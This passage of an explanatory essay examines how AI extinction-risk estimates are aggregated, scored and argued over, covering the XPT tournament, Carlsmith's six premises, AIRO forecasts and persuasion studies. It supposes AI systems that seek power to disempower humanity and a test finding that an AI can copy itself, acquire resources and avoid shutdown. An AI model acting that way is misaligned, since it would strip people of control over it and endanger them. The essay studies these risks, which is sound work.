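Researchers can also pool estimates for each premise of an argument before calculating a total. Alex Bates did this in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an entry in a 2022 essay contest run by the Future Fund, a charitable funder. Bates took six premises from a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, all of which have to be true for an out-of-control AI to cause an existential catastrophe, and asked 42 people interested in AI risk how probable each one was if the earlier ones were true. The average answers ranged from 57%, for an AI gaining enough power to disempower nearly everyone, to 97%, for strong incentives to build such AI. Multiplying the six averages gives 18.7%.

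Bates thought this hid the disagreement about each premise. So a computer picked one respondent's answer at random for each premise, multiplied the six answers, and repeated this 5,000 times. About half of the results were below 3%. The geometric mean of all the results was 1.6%, which became the headline estimate.

A case with two premises shows why the typical result is so low. Suppose half of the respondents give each premise 90% and the other half give it 10%, with answers to one premise independent of answers to the other. The four equally likely products are 81%, 9%, 9% and 1%, because one low answer is enough to make the product low. The median is 9%, but the mean is 25%, the same as multiplying the average answers of 50% and 50%.

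Independent sampling can't change the arithmetic mean of the products. It only spreads them out, so that most lie below the mean and a few lie far above it. The 1.6% figure is low because Bates summarised the results with a geometric mean. About 5% of the simulations had a risk of at least 50%, which alone puts the arithmetic mean at 2.5% or more. Bates estimates the arithmetic mean at perhaps around 15%.

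The arithmetic mean is usually the right summary of such results for making a decision. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 buildings, half with a 1% annual risk of fire and half with a 49% risk, and can't tell which are which. It should expect fires in 250 buildings a year, or 25% of them. The geometric mean of odds gives about 9%, and premiums based on that number would be too low to cover the insurer's claims. *Average probabilities, not log odds* raises the same issue with two experts who say 1% and 10%, and a listener who has no idea which to trust. If one of them is right and each is equally likely to be, the listener should estimate 5.5%, not the 3.2% given by the geometric mean of odds.

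The mean also has a weakness, as titotal's cosmologist illustrated, because a few high values chosen for no good reason can determine almost all of it. That is a reason to examine the high values, but it doesn't justify replacing the mean with a typical value and betting on that.

Bates puts less weight on the 1.6% than on the shape of the distribution, and argues that funders should spend more on finding out whether the risk is low or high, because the two cases call for different policies. This is sensible if research can determine which case we are in. But the simulation's "worlds" mix different people's answers, and many contain a set of opinions that no single respondent held all of. When Bates asked respondents directly for the overall risk, their average answer was 23.2%.

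The mixing also assumes that answers to different premises are unrelated, and Bates concedes that the method is "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters". In the example with two premises, suppose the people who give 90% to one also give 90% to the other. The products are then 81% and 1%, and the mean rises from 25% to 41%.

Bates's model also allows for only one dangerous AI. If companies built ten, each with an independent 1.6% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk would be about 15%.

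## Whether a forecaster's skill can be checked for rare, distant events

If we knew who was good at forecasting AI catastrophe, we could listen to them instead of averaging everyone's estimates. Researchers can identify good forecasters on ordinary questions. The US intelligence community sponsored four years of tournaments with more than 400 questions, such as whether the Assad government in Syria would fall in 2013. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers report in *False Dichotomy Alert* that the superforecasting programme's average Brier scores were 25% to 70% lower (better) than those of the control group, rival research teams and a prediction market of intelligence analysts with classified information.

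Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study in which superforecasters predicting 300 days ahead could tell events that would happen from events that wouldn't as reliably as regular forecasters predicting 60 days ahead.

A record like this needs about 100 questions to separate skill from luck, according to a participant in the original tournaments writing in Telling the Future's *the forecasting proficiency test*. Collecting that many took nine months. Hubinger's forecast will provide one result, in 2036.

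### Taleb's objection

Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former options trader who writes about extreme events, thinks forecasting tournaments are the wrong tool for assessing catastrophes. In 2022 he and his co-authors called the superforecasting programme a "masquerade" that tried to build survival functions from contests. A survival function gives the probability that a loss exceeds each possible size, such as the probability that a war kills more than a million people, or more than 100 million. With such losses, one extreme event can cause more harm than all the ordinary ones combined. Tetlock and colleagues illustrate the worry with a forecaster who predicts next year's global temperature 10% more accurately but misses a 1 in 10,000 chance of a sudden three-degree rise.

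Tetlock and colleagues reply that the tournaments never had this aim. The sponsors wanted better answers to questions that would resolve soon, and the question writers picked events they thought had a 10% to 90% chance of happening. Tetlock and colleagues concede that there are sound statistical reasons to expect their methods to help less as events become rarer, but nobody knows how quickly the benefit disappears.

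They also argue that Taleb needs probabilities himself. He accepts that some claims of catastrophic risk are frivolous, but it is hard to see how anyone could identify the frivolous ones without judging how likely the catastrophes are. If such claims couldn't be dismissed, anyone with a frightening enough story could block genetically modified crops or the Large Hadron Collider.

That is a good reply to Taleb, but for p(doom) the concession matters more. In the XPT, the superforecasters' median probability of extinction by AI was 0.38%, far outside the range of probabilities in which they earned their reputation.

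### How many forecasts would expose an alarmist?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor estimate how hard it is to check forecasts of rare events. In their thought experiment, forecaster F always reports the true probability. Forecaster G does the same, except that G never goes below 1%. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the two forecasters answer different questions. They estimate that it would take around 100 million forecasts with the logarithmic score, or a trillion with the Brier score, for F to have a 95% chance of the better record. They conclude that nobody could detect a forecaster who systematically overestimates very small risks.

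To check this, let ε be G's minimum of 0.01 and p the true probability. The forecasters differ only when p is below ε. On those questions, G's expected extra penalty under the Brier score is (ε − p)², which averages ε²/3. Under the logarithmic score it is

p ln(p/ε) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − ε)),

which averages about ε/4. Only a share ε of all questions is affected, so G's disadvantage per question, δ, is ε³/3 with the Brier score and ε²/4 with the logarithmic score. Those are 0.00000033 and 0.000025.

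Luck easily hides differences this small. Let σ² be the variance of one forecaster's score from question to question, which is about 0.25 for the logarithmic score and 0.039 for the Brier score. If each forecaster answers N separate questions, F has a 95% chance of coming out ahead when

N = 2 × 1.645² × σ²/δ².

That gives about 2 billion questions with the logarithmic score and 2 trillion with the Brier score. Narayanan and Kapoor left out the constants and kept only 1/ε⁴ and 1/ε⁶, so their figures are, if anything, too low for this design.

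The design is unusually unfavourable, though. When F and G answer different questions, F may face more surprises by chance. If they answer the same questions, as people in a tournament usually do, their scores are identical whenever p is above 1%, and that luck cancels out. The number of questions needed then depends on the variance of the difference between their scores, which is about ε²/4 with the logarithmic score and ε⁴/3 with the Brier score. That number falls to roughly 11/ε² and 8/ε², respectively. If every question has a true probability below 1%, it falls again, to 11/ε and 8/ε.

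| Design | Logarithmic score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Different questions | 2 billion | 2 trillion |
| Same questions | 110,000 | 80,000 |
| Same questions, all with true probabilities below 1% | 1,100 | 800 |

The last row is approximate but easy to understand. Out of 1,100 such events, five or six should happen, while G's forecasts imply 11.

Larger exaggerations are easier to detect. Narayanan and Kapoor ask how we could choose between someone who puts a risk at 1% and someone who puts it at one in a million. Suppose these two forecasters give those same probabilities for each of 300 independent events, and none of the events happens. The chance of that is almost 100% if the one-in-a-million forecasts are right, but only 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, if the 1% forecasts are right. A few hundred questions would therefore give a likelihood ratio of about 20 in favour of the lower forecasts.

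"Undetectable" is therefore too strong a word for rare events in general. An insurer or an intelligence agency with enough rare events to ask about could catch a forecaster like G. But the number of questions needed grows as the probabilities shrink, and exposing a forecaster who never gave a probability below 1 in 10,000 would take about 110,000 questions even in the most favourable design. The calculation also holds only if the events are independent, but the same breakthrough or law could affect hundreds of AI outcomes at once.

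A good record on one kind of event may not carry over to another. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster with an excellent record on elections who predicts, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. Nobody would prepare for a landing because of that record. Similarly, a forecaster could be well calibrated on 1,000 unlikely events, such as coups and bridge collapses, and know nothing about controlling superintelligence.

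Narayanan and Kapoor add that the logarithmic score pushes unsure forecasters towards the top of their range, because a forecast of 0% for an event that happens receives an infinite penalty. But the score is proper, meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they actually believe, so the best report is the average of the range, not its top. As Narayanan and Kapoor point out in a note, that average may still be much higher than the figure the forecasters consider typical.

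### Forecasts over 25 years

Most old long-range forecasts can't tell us much about skill, because many were too imprecise to score, as Open Philanthropy found. An exception comes from questions that Tetlock put to 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997. He asked them how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years, and in 1997 also how likely various borders were to change. The last 25-year forecasts became scorable in 2022. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, give these average Brier scores:

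| Forecasts | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear weapons, others | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Nuclear weapons, base rate | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders, specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders, others | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders, base rate | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

The base-rate rows show the score for giving every country the average rate of change, a rate nobody could have known in advance. Specialists in nuclear proliferation comfortably beat that benchmark at 10 and 25 years. Over 25 years, they gave an average probability of 72% to the cases in which a country declared itself a nuclear power and 9% to the rest, while other forecasters gave 52% and 13%. Specialists in border disputes had no advantage over other forecasters, and errors about borders grew about two and a half times as fast with time as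 errors about proliferation.

This is evidence against the view that forecasting decades ahead is always futile. Tetlock's earlier research found that accuracy declined as forecasts looked further ahead, but it did not directly test forecasts more than five years out.

The evidence is thin, however. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed their nuclear status, so the specialists' success depends on three countries. Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a reasonable chance of success, and they describe the period as placid. The forecasters also had to answer in steps of 10 percentage points, and 65% of their answers were zero. Someone who believed in a 1% risk could not report it, so the study cannot be used to check forecasts of very rare events.

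In 1997 Tetlock also asked about the use of nuclear weapons in combat, which resembles AI catastrophe more closely. The proliferation specialists put the risk at 5% within 10 years and 11% within 25, while the other forecasters put it at 13% and 18%. No such attack happened, so the specialists scored better. But their forecasts for 50 and 100 years, 29% and 40%, were almost the same as the others' 30% and 42%. Tetlock and colleagues conclude that knowing who did better so far doesn't reduce the uncertainty about the century as a whole.

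The specialists' better scores may not reflect better judgement. If the true risk had been 5% a year, the world would still have had a 28% chance of avoiding nuclear war for 25 years. If a war had broken out before 2007, the specialists would have had the worse Brier scores, 0.85 against 0.73. Similarly, the record of people with low p(doom) figures will look better than their critics' until a catastrophe happens, even if their estimates are too low.

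### The first results from the XPT

The XPT offered a more direct test, because the same people forecast both near-term events and human extinction. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap that chance could explain. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

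Both groups underestimated AI progress. The table gives the average probability they assigned to the actual results on three tests of language models (competition mathematics, general knowledge and long-text comprehension) and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
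| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If the four outcomes were independent, the experts' forecasts would have made the whole set about 65 times as probable as the superforecasters' did. But general progress in language models would make all four more likely, so together they are closer to one surprise than to four. The superforecasters were closer on green technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the experts expected $3.50. The actual cost was $7.50. The two groups may therefore have different strengths, even though they were about equally accurate overall.

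The experts forecast AI progress better than the superforecasters did, which is some reason to take the experts' higher estimate of extinction risk (3%, against 0.38%) more seriously. The reason is stronger if the two groups disagree about extinction because they disagree about progress.

Individual participants failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of the group's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but there was only weak evidence that the median beat the no-change algorithm and no evidence that it beat the trend algorithm.

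The algorithms did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or trends that continued. A no-change rule would also give human extinction a probability of 0%, and that forecast would get a perfect score whenever it was checked, because no one could check it after an extinction.

Most importantly for p(doom), the institute found no significant correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-run risks. The most accurate forecasters disagreed about those risks roughly as much as the least accurate did, so asking only the most accurate would not settle the dispute. But the institute could have missed a real relationship, because it measured accuracy on only 38 questions, few of them about AI, and identifying skill takes about 100.

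More questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%, so a yes would count heavily in the experts' favour.

### Scoring forecasters against each other

Researchers can reward people for predicting what other good forecasters will say, instead of waiting until 2100 to see who was right. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes dividing forecasters with strong records into two independent groups. Each person earns more the closer their forecast is to the other group's median. The XPT used this kind of incentive for its long-run questions.

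Karger and colleagues explain the reasoning with an example in which three people estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and win a prize only if they all give the same number. A lazy guess is zero, a quick search suggests 100 million, and serious modelling leads to 500 million. If all three say 500 million, nobody can gain by changing their answer alone. But the same is true if they all say 100 million, or all say zero.

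Karger and colleagues add three assumptions to remove the lazy outcomes. Anna always does the work, Bob and Charlie know that somebody does, and everyone who does the work expects others who do it to reach the same answer. The only stable outcome is then 500 million.

The method works on questions that researchers can check. In a randomised experiment, forecasters who had to predict each other's forecasts were as accurate as those scored against real outcomes, and both groups were more accurate than a control group with no incentive to be accurate. Karger and colleagues then used the method to rank 13 US government policies by their effect on COVID deaths.

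Scoring forecasters on how well they predict another group's median relies on assumptions that are harder to meet for AI catastrophe. A forecaster who privately puts the risk at 10% but expects the other group's median to be 1% would expect to score best by answering 1%. Karger and colleagues reply that people with strong records have little reason to expect bias from others like them, and that large teams share what they know. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. This reply works well when people differ because some have facts that others lack, but it helps less with p(doom), where people who have read the same articles disagree about what they imply.

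Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that more forecasting effort brings estimates of AI extinction risk closer to the truth. They also point out that the XPT's published medians give future participants an obvious number to copy, so a later tournament could produce closer agreement even if nobody had learned anything.

In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock make a more modest case for reciprocal scoring. They argue that even small improvements confined to the next one to five years would save a very large number of lives in expectation. That would justify using the method to plan for the near future, but a risk estimate for 2100 would still need other support.

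### When small harms are evidence about large ones

Another approach is to score forecasts of AI disasters that most people would survive. In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), which Harford called the Automatic AI Risks Outlook. Each week, four AI models search the web, read sources and estimate the probabilities of a range of harms, and AIRO publishes the median estimate for each harm.

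The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the first results. The models put the probability of AI causing a catastrophe killing at least 10% of people at 0.01% within 12 months, 0.47% by the end of 2030 and 6% by 2050. Their individual estimates for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. Twelve days later, Harford gave the 2050 figure as under 5%, perhaps because the weekly forecast had changed.

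The models also forecast cumulative losses from human-caused epidemics, cyber incidents and misalignment incidents. These forecasts use lower thresholds, such as 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage. An expensive cyberattack that killed nobody could meet the threshold, so the forecasts cover more than deaths.

AI forecasters deserve to be taken seriously. In July 2026 an AI model matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, the institute's own benchmark, and in September an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a public forecasting contest. But Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* points out that researchers still need to learn how this skill declines on less conventional questions. About a year earlier, the institute found that AI systems did significantly worse at conditional forecasts, such as how one event would change the probability of another. AIRO also publishes conditional forecasts.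 In one, the models' estimate of the probability of catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42 on the condition that AI improves faster than they forecast over the next six months.

The near-term forecasts for catastrophe itself won't provide much of a test. The forecast risk is 0.01% in the first year and 0.47% by the end of 2030, so the yearly risk has to rise about fourteenfold after the first year. A 2027 without a catastrophe is therefore almost certain according to the models, and it would be almost no evidence about whether the estimate of 6% by 2050 is right.

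Harford suggests that smaller losses might be evidence about larger risks. As with asteroids, this is most plausible when the same process causes both. Records of small epidemics can help estimate the risk of large ones, but criminals could keep using AI to steal $220 billion at a time without the risk of extinction changing.

A small harm can also be informative, even if it isn't a scaled-down catastrophe, when it is more likely under a theory that AI is dangerous than under a theory that it is safe. Suppose someone has a 10% credence in the first theory and thinks a misalignment incident above AIRO's threshold has a 30% chance of happening by 2030 if that theory is true and a 3% chance if it isn't. Their credence should rise to about 53% if the incident happens by then and fall to about 7% if it doesn't. A criminal cyberattack that is equally likely under both theories should leave their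 credence at 10%. AIRO's separate forecasts for misalignment are therefore more useful for this purpose than a total for all harm involving AI.

Even a misalignment incident would be hard to use to estimate the rate of catastrophe, because people would react to it. The incident could show that AI was more dangerous than most people had thought, but governments might then ban the kind of system responsible, making another incident less likely.

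## Whether argument and evidence change the estimates

The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. He found that NASA's managers put the risk of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while its working engineers put it at about 1 in 100. By the managers' estimate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for nearly 300 years and expected to lose only one.

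Feynman criticised the figure part by part. About 1 in 24 earlier rocket flights had failed (121 of nearly 2,900). He thought careful engineers might get the failure rate of solid rockets below 1 in 100, but probably not down to 1 in 1,000. Rubber seals in the shuttle's boosters had eroded on earlier flights, once by a third of their radius. NASA had called this a safety factor of three, because the seal hadn't burned through. Feynman replied that the designers had never meant the seals to erode at all.

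The shuttle flew 135 times, and two flights ended in disaster. Looking back, NASA analysts put the risk at roughly 1 in 10 on the earliest flights, falling to about 1 in 90 by the end of the programme. So the engineers may also have been too optimistic, by a factor of ten.

The flight record alone could not have shown this. Challenger was lost on the programme's 25th flight. The probability of 24 safe flights followed by a loss is 0.80% if the risk per flight is 1 in 10 and 0.79% if it is 1 in 100, so the record barely helps to choose between those estimates. If the risk is 1 in 100,000, the probability is about 0.001%, nearly 800 times lower. That is strong evidence against the managers' estimate, but it became available only after seven people had died. The evidence about seals and rockets existed before the launch. Nobody could correct an estimate of human extinction afterwards, so any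 correction has to come from criticism based on evidence available beforehand.

### Four months of argument in the XPT

The XPT tested whether people who disagree about such risks can correct one another. It ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, split almost evenly between superforecasters and experts on AI, nuclear war, climate change, biological threats or extinction in general. Ezra Karger, the Forecasting Research Institute's research director, explained the design to Rodriguez and Harris (2024) in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*.

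Participants made their forecasts in four stages. They first forecast privately. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and could revise their answers. Next, the organisers merged the teams so that the two groups had to argue with each other. Finally, each team looked at other teams' forecasts and could revise again. Everyone forecast the main risks for 2030, 2050 and 2100, plus a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions.

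The organisers gave cash prizes to the participants whose comments and explanations their teammates voted most helpful. The institute also set money aside to reward accurate short-run forecasts in 2024 and 2030. Participants wrote more than five million words explaining their forecasts.

According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the hope was that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would lead both groups to the same good forecasts. Their medians for 2100 were still far apart at the end of the tournament. In the table, the experts in the AI rows are AI experts, and those in the other rows come from every field.

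| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction caused by AI, first private forecast | 6% | 0.5% |
| Extinction caused by AI, final forecast | 3% | 0.38% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI, final forecast | 12% | 2.13% |
| Extinction from any cause, final forecast | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe from any cause, final forecast | 20% | 9% |

The AI experts' median halved, narrowing their gap with the superforecasters from 5.5 percentage points to about 2.6, so argument may have had some effect. The experts' median was still eight times the superforecasters', down from 12 times, and the superforecasters had moved slightly away from the experts. Karger puts little weight on the change, partly because news during those months may have reassured the experts.

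Dropout could also have lowered the median without anyone changing their mind. Suppose five experts start at 1%, 3%, 6%, 12% and 30%, so their median is 6%. If the two most worried leave, the median of the remaining three is 3%. About half the experts left. Karger thinks that those who left mostly wouldn't have changed their estimates and that the final figures are representative, but this makes it harder to attribute the halving to persuasion.

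### Why so few people moved

Some of the arguments were poor. Karger recalls experts who based their forecasts on Toby Ord's book and superforecasters who answered that Ord was one random philosopher, and these exchanges were unproductive. Other conversations were excellent, and he remembers people admitting that they had forgotten a key fact.

The format did not help participants persuade each other. One participant, commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, recalled that feedback often took more than a week, by which time he had forgotten his own reasoning. He also said his teammates were mostly anonymous usernames. Another said he had changed his mind in many good conversations but was unsure whether he had ever done so in a comment thread. A third wondered whether belonging to a team had made people more stubborn.

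Karger and colleagues suggested in 2025 that the result may instead arise because people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, and do so more freely when their forecasts can't be proved wrong for decades. This would make the result less puzzling, they argue, than if participants were Bayesians weighing weak evidence about the distant future. In support, they report that the strongest believers in AI risk made especially extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. These participants also overestimated other people's long-run forecasts.

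The first of these findings can be explained without bias, since someone who expects AI to become dangerous only after it surpasses humans will make ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100. Karger himself says that an exponential curve is hard to tell from a flat line near its start. Overestimating how much other people worry is better evidence of bias, though a person can misjudge other people's views without misjudging AI. Neither finding explains why the superforecasters held to their estimates.

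Lasting disagreement doesn't by itself show that anyone is irrational. In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that two Bayesians who start from the same prior cannot disagree once their current credences are common knowledge. The XPT's participants could see one another's forecasts, but they had no reason to share a prior. The Forecasting Research Institute found no correlation between short-run accuracy and beliefs about existential risk, so the results so far haven't given either side reason to change its view.

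### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried people

Some readers of the XPT thought the superforecasters had never been properly exposed to the case for AI risk. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes another study, which the institute ran in April and May 2023 with 22 people and one main question. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts who had put the probability of extinction from AI below 1% in the XPT. The other group, whom the study calls "concerned", were AI safety researchers and generalists. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, had recommended many of them.

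Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the study and the median concerned participant spent 31. They read background material, argued online and held one-to-one video calls every two weeks, in which each had to summarise the other's view. They were forecasting whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The study defined that as extinction, or a collapse that keeps the population below one million or world output below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. A future in which AI ruled over billions of humans wouldn't count, so these figures are probably lower than the same people's estimates of disempowerment.

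| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Median at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Mean at the start | 0.54% | 28.4% |
| Mean at the end | 0.46% | 23.8% |
| Range at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |

The sceptics' median estimate rose while their mean fell, so it is hard to say that they moved at all. Six of the concerned group lowered their estimates and none raised them, but only one of the six credited something that sounds like an argument, a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans appeared. Three responded to evidence from the news rather than from the sceptics, citing how governments and the public had reacted to GPT-4, which OpenAI had just released. One of those three went from 60% to 30%.

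Misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the main cause of the disagreement. In a survey at the end, each side listed the other's best arguments, and the lists mostly matched what the other side had written for itself. Both groups knew that the sceptics think killing everyone is hard and distrust theory without real examples, and that the concerned group thinks alignment is hard and that competition makes companies careless. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary pointed out one telling gap. The sceptics' version of the concerned group's case left out its first argument, that survival requires many things to go right.

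### What would change their minds

The study also looked for *cruxes*, questions whose answers, due by 2030, would shift people's estimates for 2100. A good crux must be important and reasonably likely to go either way. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of someone who puts the risk at 25% and the chance of some reassuring event at 20%. If the event happens, their estimate of the risk falls to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, their estimate rises to 29.7%.

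The question whose answer should bring the two sides closest together was whether METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. A yes would raise the typical sceptic's estimate from 0.1% to 1%, though sceptics gave a yes only about a 1% chance. A no would reassure the concerned group, because years of progress would have passed without the danger appearing. Even so, the gap between a typical pair from opposite sides should narrow only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

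Arithmetic accounts for some of this apparent stubbornness. By the rule that Hickman's sceptic broke, a person at 0.1% can't expect more than a 10% chance of later moving to 1% or above. Also, if two people agree on how likely each answer to a question is, they can't expect the answer to bring their estimates closer on average. Suppose both give some alarming event a 20% chance. One would move from 25% to 45% if it happened and to 20% if it didn't, and the other would move from 1% to 3% or to 0.5%. The gap between them would be 42 points if the event happened and 19.5 points if it didn't. Weighted by the chances, that averages 24 points, the same as their gap now.

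A question can narrow a gap like that on average only if the two sides forecast it differently. Such questions are scarce, because in the XPT people who disagreed about the long-run risk gave surprisingly similar short-run forecasts. The study tested cruxes one at a time, so several surprises in the same direction might move people much further. Nobody has good evidence on whether people can predict how they will update.

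The two groups mostly differed on what information would change their estimates. A year-long war between major powers would make the concerned group more worried, perhaps because it would set off a race to build AI. Sceptics would worry more if forecasters came to expect a technology capable of killing everyone, or if an AI intentionally swung a democratic election. Near-term economic effects and many measures of AI progress, which take up much of the public argument, would do little to change either group's estimates.

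Each side expected to learn most from a change of mind among people it trusted. These were alignment researchers for the concerned group and the XPT's superforecasters for the sceptics. Neither group cared as much about the people the other trusted. That can be sensible, since trusted people usually change their minds for a reason. But if each group waits for its own members to change their minds first, a good argument from outside may have no effect for a long time.

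### Different worlds, or different dates

The two sides agreed about more than a reader would expect from their headline figures. Sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. Over the next thousand years, sceptics saw a 30% chance of a very bad outcome from AI and the concerned group saw 40%. The longer period explains only part of this agreement, because the question also covered more outcomes than the main one, including AI halving the population or making life miserable.

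The two groups disagreed about how soon AI would have as much power over humans as humans have over other species. The concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450.

The disagreement about dates reflected broader views of how the world works. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they saw it as resilient. The concerned group started from the extinctions of large animals that followed the arrival of humans, and was more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps. The groups also disagreed about human cooperation. Sceptics gave a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI but not deploy it widely, because of coordinated decisions or prohibitive costs, while the concerned group gave 4%.

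The XPT found a similar pattern. People who feared AI more also tended to fear pandemics and nuclear war more. Karger points out that this could reflect temperament or a correct belief that the risks are connected. Such worldviews are open to criticism. Historians can examine how close the Cold War came to disaster, for example, which Karger suggests as a test case. But nothing we learn about AI by 2030 is likely to settle which worldview is right.

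### Carlsmith's six premises

Feynman could challenge NASA's figure by examining the shuttle's parts. Joe Carlsmith's 2021 report similarly divided an estimate of AI risk into the six premises that Bates's survey used. Carlsmith gave each premise a probability of being true by 2070, assuming that the earlier ones were true.

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI that is highly capable, makes plans and understands its strategic position | 65% |
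| They have strong incentives to build and deploy it | 80% |
| Building it so that it doesn't seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building a version that does but still looks attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

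Multiplying the premises' probabilities gives about 5%. A critic who thinks alignment will be fairly easy can lower the third premise to 10%, leave the rest alone and arrive at 1.3%. Because each premise has its own estimate, the critic and the author can see that they disagree about alignment and not about, say, whether companies will want to build such systems. Someone who had heard only the 5% total would have had to guess where they disagreed.

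Carlsmith raised his own total to more than 10% in 2022. Moving just the two 40% premises to 57% would be enough to produce that increase. In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment put the same premises to 21 superforecasters, whose median for the whole argument was about 1%. Carlsmith's figure is about ten times theirs, close to the eightfold gap between the XPT's two groups, so spelling out the premises didn't remove the disagreement.

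Critics of the method think that multiplying the probabilities of many steps makes the answer too low, an error Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination, gave each about 50%, and arrived at about 2%, but Trump won. One miss can't refute a 2% forecast, but passing the early stages was evidence that Trump was stronger than Silver thought, so the estimates for the later stages should have been much higher than 50%.

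People also tend to avoid saying 95% about anything uncertain, and that caution compounds over six premises. If every premise gets 80%, the product is 26%. At 60% it is under 5%. The product also excludes any catastrophe that might come about in a way the six premises leave out.

The bias can also favour pessimists. If survival requires six things to go right, and each is given a 60% chance, survival has a probability of under 5% and doom more than 95%. In the 2023 study, each side described the other's outcome as requiring a long chain of events. A person can test for the bias by breaking both outcomes into steps. If catastrophe and survival each come out at 5%, the probabilities add up to 10% instead of 100%, so at least some of the steps are wrong.

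Carlsmith's premises are still harder to criticise than NASA's seals. His first two concern what companies can build and want to build, and new evidence about both appears every year. But there is no record comparable to the 2,900 rocket flights for testing the step from a trillion dollars of damage to permanent disempowerment.

### An evening at Harvard

Arguments change newcomers' estimates more easily than experts'. In March 2026 about 180 people came to a Harvard event on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Soares argued for 13 minutes that advanced AI threatens human extinction. A moderator then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising common objections, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

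*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compares the answers of 89 people who completed a survey before and after the event. Their mean estimate of the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment, assuming that companies develop AI largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them and 54 didn't change them.

| Previous familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
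|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Self-described expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The fall in the experts' estimates comes from two people. A Bayesian would predict the rest of the pattern, because an argument should change someone's estimate the first time they hear it, not the fifth. This may also help explain why months of discussion changed estimates so little in the XPT, where many experts already had settled views.

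But the same pattern would appear if a confident speaker impressed people who didn't know the counterarguments. The audience also became more confident in their estimates, which fits either account. Soares is one of the survey's two authors, there was no comparison group, and people may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker they had just heard. An experiment could separate the two accounts by having half the audience hear an equally able sceptic instead. If newcomers in that half lowered their estimates by 12 points, the first result would mainly show that newcomers agree with whoever spoke last.

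### Faster progress and the LEAP panel

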